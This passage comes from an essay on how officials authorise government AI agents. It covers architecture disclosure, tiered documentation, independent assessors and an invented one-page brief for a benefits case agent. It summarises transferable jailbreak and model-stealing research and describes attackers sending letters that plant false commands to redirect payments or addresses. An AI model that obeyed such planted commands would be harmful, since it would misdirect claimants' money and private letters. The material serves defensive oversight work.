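A long file can create false confidence, because its length is no evidence that the safeguards work. Suppliers also object to disclosure because of cost and secrecy. And a diagram of the model's internals could make an official think somebody understands them, when even the developer can't fully explain them.

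### What an attacker gains from the architecture

Cryptography has a well-known answer to the objection about leaks. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Designers of computer systems have since adopted the same principle, keeping passwords and keys secret and assuming that an attacker will learn the rest.

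Suppose a leaked diagram of the case agent shows that the first payment to a new account waits three days unless the letter is marked "urgent". An attacker would write "urgent" to skip the wait. The agency could try to keep the rule secret, but genuine claimants and former staff would soon work it out. It would be safer to release an urgent payment only after a clerk has phoned the claimant on a number already in the file, because the diagram would then be much less useful to a thief.

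Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to designers, and following it doesn't remove the risk of publishing an architecture diagram, because few agencies have fixed every weakness the diagram would reveal. Carroll uses the principle only to argue that agencies should publish their most important security requirements and which officials can approve what. She would keep vulnerabilities and implementation details private.

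Research suggests that keeping a model's details secret offers only partial protection. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to develop strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models whose weights they had never seen. The attack worked about 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2.

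Outsiders can also discover facts that a developer has kept private. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries to recover the final layers of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. This revealed the width of the models' internal representations, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. They recovered only a small part of each model, and OpenAI and Google later changed their services to make the attack harder.

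Suppliers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the figures aren't estimates of today's risk. They still support a cautious view that hiding a model slows some attackers without stopping them. Anyone can download Harbour-13B and practise attacking it, so a thief may find its name more useful than anything else in the case agent's file, including the diagram of the servers.

Neither experiment compared attackers who had a system's diagram with attackers who didn't, and an agency would need that comparison to quantify the harm from a leak. The Medicare breach is only one case, but it began at a public web page, which suggests that an intruder may not need documents.

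### How officials use technical documents

In the best recent account of how officials use documents, Carroll finds that many authorising officials don't know each system's technology well, so they treat complete and familiar paperwork as a sign that the team is competent. A file that "looks right" gets through review more easily, regardless of how secure the system is. Some assessors ask for physical hardware documents for cloud systems, where they make no sense. Few assessors have the skills to examine a model's training data or the limits of its decisions.

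Excessive secrecy also causes delays and duplicate work. Some officials keep unclassified documents on classified networks or restrict access to blank templates, which contain nothing to protect. A security firm reviewed 20 of its own assessment projects and found that problems with passwords or portal access had delayed more than half of them. DoD guards some files so closely that an official may not know another official has already assessed the same technology, and the agency then pays for the same assessment twice.

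Carroll draws on government documents, testimony and practitioners' experiences, and illustrates the process with an invented drone programme. She looked for baseline figures on how long approvals take and found none. Her evidence shows how the process goes wrong, but not how often. She also studies delays and doesn't examine whether better diagrams help officials make better decisions.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) comes closer to that question. It reports a series of experiments in which a total of 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants could see how a simple model weighed each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its inputs and prediction. Those who saw the weights were better at predicting the model's output but worse at spotting and correcting its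 large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The volunteers weren't government officials, and their models were far simpler than a language model. Still, the result counts against the assumption that more detail always improves oversight. It fits Carroll's account of officials with too many systems and too little time.

Carroll's remedy relies less on documents. Once a system meets the most important controls, she would replace the rest of the checklist with continuous, unannounced attacks by automated AI testers. For the case agent, an official would learn more from a result such as "3 of 1,000 attacks changed a bank account" than from a 40-page description of the filter. She acknowledges that the tests can be wrong and that people may trust them too readily. Officials would also learn little from a passed test about permissions that the tester never tried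 to use.

### Tiered views and an independent assessor

A sensible compromise is to give people different views of the same architecture:

- The brief is a single page for the authorising official, the agency head and anyone else who may have to fund or halt the system.
- The working file holds the diagrams, permission table, bill of materials and test results. The system owner, the assessors and the security analysts on duty use it.
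- The restricted file contains unrepaired weaknesses, exact alert settings and the location of keys. Only a few named people can open it.

Leaders should have the right to open the working file at any time and to question the people who wrote it. Otherwise, staff could keep an awkward fact from leaders by leaving it out of the brief. The analysts on duty also need the working file in advance, so that they don't have to request access to the permission table during an attack.

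An independent technical assessor would check that the brief matches the running system. The assessor should report to the authorising official and should not work for the supplier or the manager responsible for delivering the project. For the case agent, the assessor would log in with the agent's credentials, try to change two cases from one letter, and record what happened. This test takes a few minutes and provides better evidence than a signed statement that the limit exists.

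Finding enough assessors will be difficult, judging by the contractor certification programme, though that programme checks companies' general security and not AI systems. Smith's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (2026) reports that about 80,000 defence contractors needed certification at the programme's middle level, while only 92 organisations had approval to assess them in December 2025. That is roughly 870 contractors for each organisation. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) explains that the July 2026 suspension of the programme's second phase put the coming requirement for independent assessments on hold but left self-assessments in place.

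Agencies can manage with fewer assessors if they use them only where the harm could be serious. If an assessment takes a team three weeks, one team can complete about 15 in a 45-week working year. Checking 300 AI systems annually would take 20 teams, but checking only the 40 with the most dangerous permissions would take three. The letter sorter could do without an independent assessor, since a clerk opens every letter. Small agencies could share a team. Few people know both language models and benefits work, so the team would need one person for each.

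A busy official may sign whatever the assessor recommends, which leaves the real decision to someone with no authority to accept the risk. It would help if assessors reported what they had tested, what they had found and how sure they were, and left the recommendation to the system owner. They should also state any disagreement with the owner directly in the brief.

### A brief for the case agent

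The agency and its test results here are invented, but the brief shows how much can fit on one page.

| Case agent 4.2 | For the authorising official, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Authorise for 12 months, authorise for six, or refuse and keep six clerks on the work |
| What it does | Handles about 10,000 letters and emails a month, updates case records and sends standard replies |
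| Security rating | HIGH, because false commands could redirect payments |
| Who can influence it | Anyone who can post a letter or send an email |
| What it can do | Read one case per letter, change its address, propose new bank details |
| What it can't do | Approve bank details, change a second case from the same letter, or alter its own log |
| Worst loss from one attack | About $2,400 if the limits work; $360,000 in one evening if they fail |
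| Expected failures | One false bank change every 20 months if reviewers catch 90%; every seven months if they catch 70% |
| Test results | In 1,000 emails, a tester who saw every reply changed no bank details but planted three false addresses. Reviewers caught 18 of 20 fake requests |
| Model | Harbour-13B 2.1. Attackers can download it and practise |
| What we don't know | Which websites the supplier used for training, and whether the data includes personal records |
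| Who can stop it | The security analyst on duty, without asking. Clerks take over, starting with urgent hardship claims. Last practised 20 November |
| Whom to notify | The payments office at once; CISA within one hour of identifying an incident |
| Departure from official advice | The Five Eyes agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. We ask you to accept sensitive work because a person approves every bank change |
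| Bring it back to you if | It gets a new tool or connection, a new model exceeds the agreed limits, or reviewers catch fewer than 80% of fakes |
| Independent assessor | Confirmed the one-case limit on the running system. One software package remains unexplained. Prefers six months because of the false addresses |

The row on the worst loss shows how much depends on the one-case limit, so the assessor should test that limit first. The official has a real choice to make about the three false addresses. A private letter could go to a stranger, and for someone hiding from a violent relative, that could be far worse than a missing payment. The official might authorise the system for six months on condition that a person approves address changes for protected claimants.

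The brief leaves out the list of 214 software packages, the servers' network addresses and the model's internal design. An official who wants any of these can open the working file. The brief would still interest an attacker, because it includes the model's name and how often reviewers make mistakes. The agency could publish a version without those rows so claimants know what the agent does with their letters.

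An agency can test the brief before relying on it. It could write two versions for a fictional system, a safer one and one in which the agent can change every case, and give each to 20 officials from other departments. If 18 officials sign the safer version and 17 sign the dangerous one, the row on permissions isn't affecting their decisions, and the agency should rewrite the brief. If only six sign the dangerous version, officials are reading that row and acting on it.
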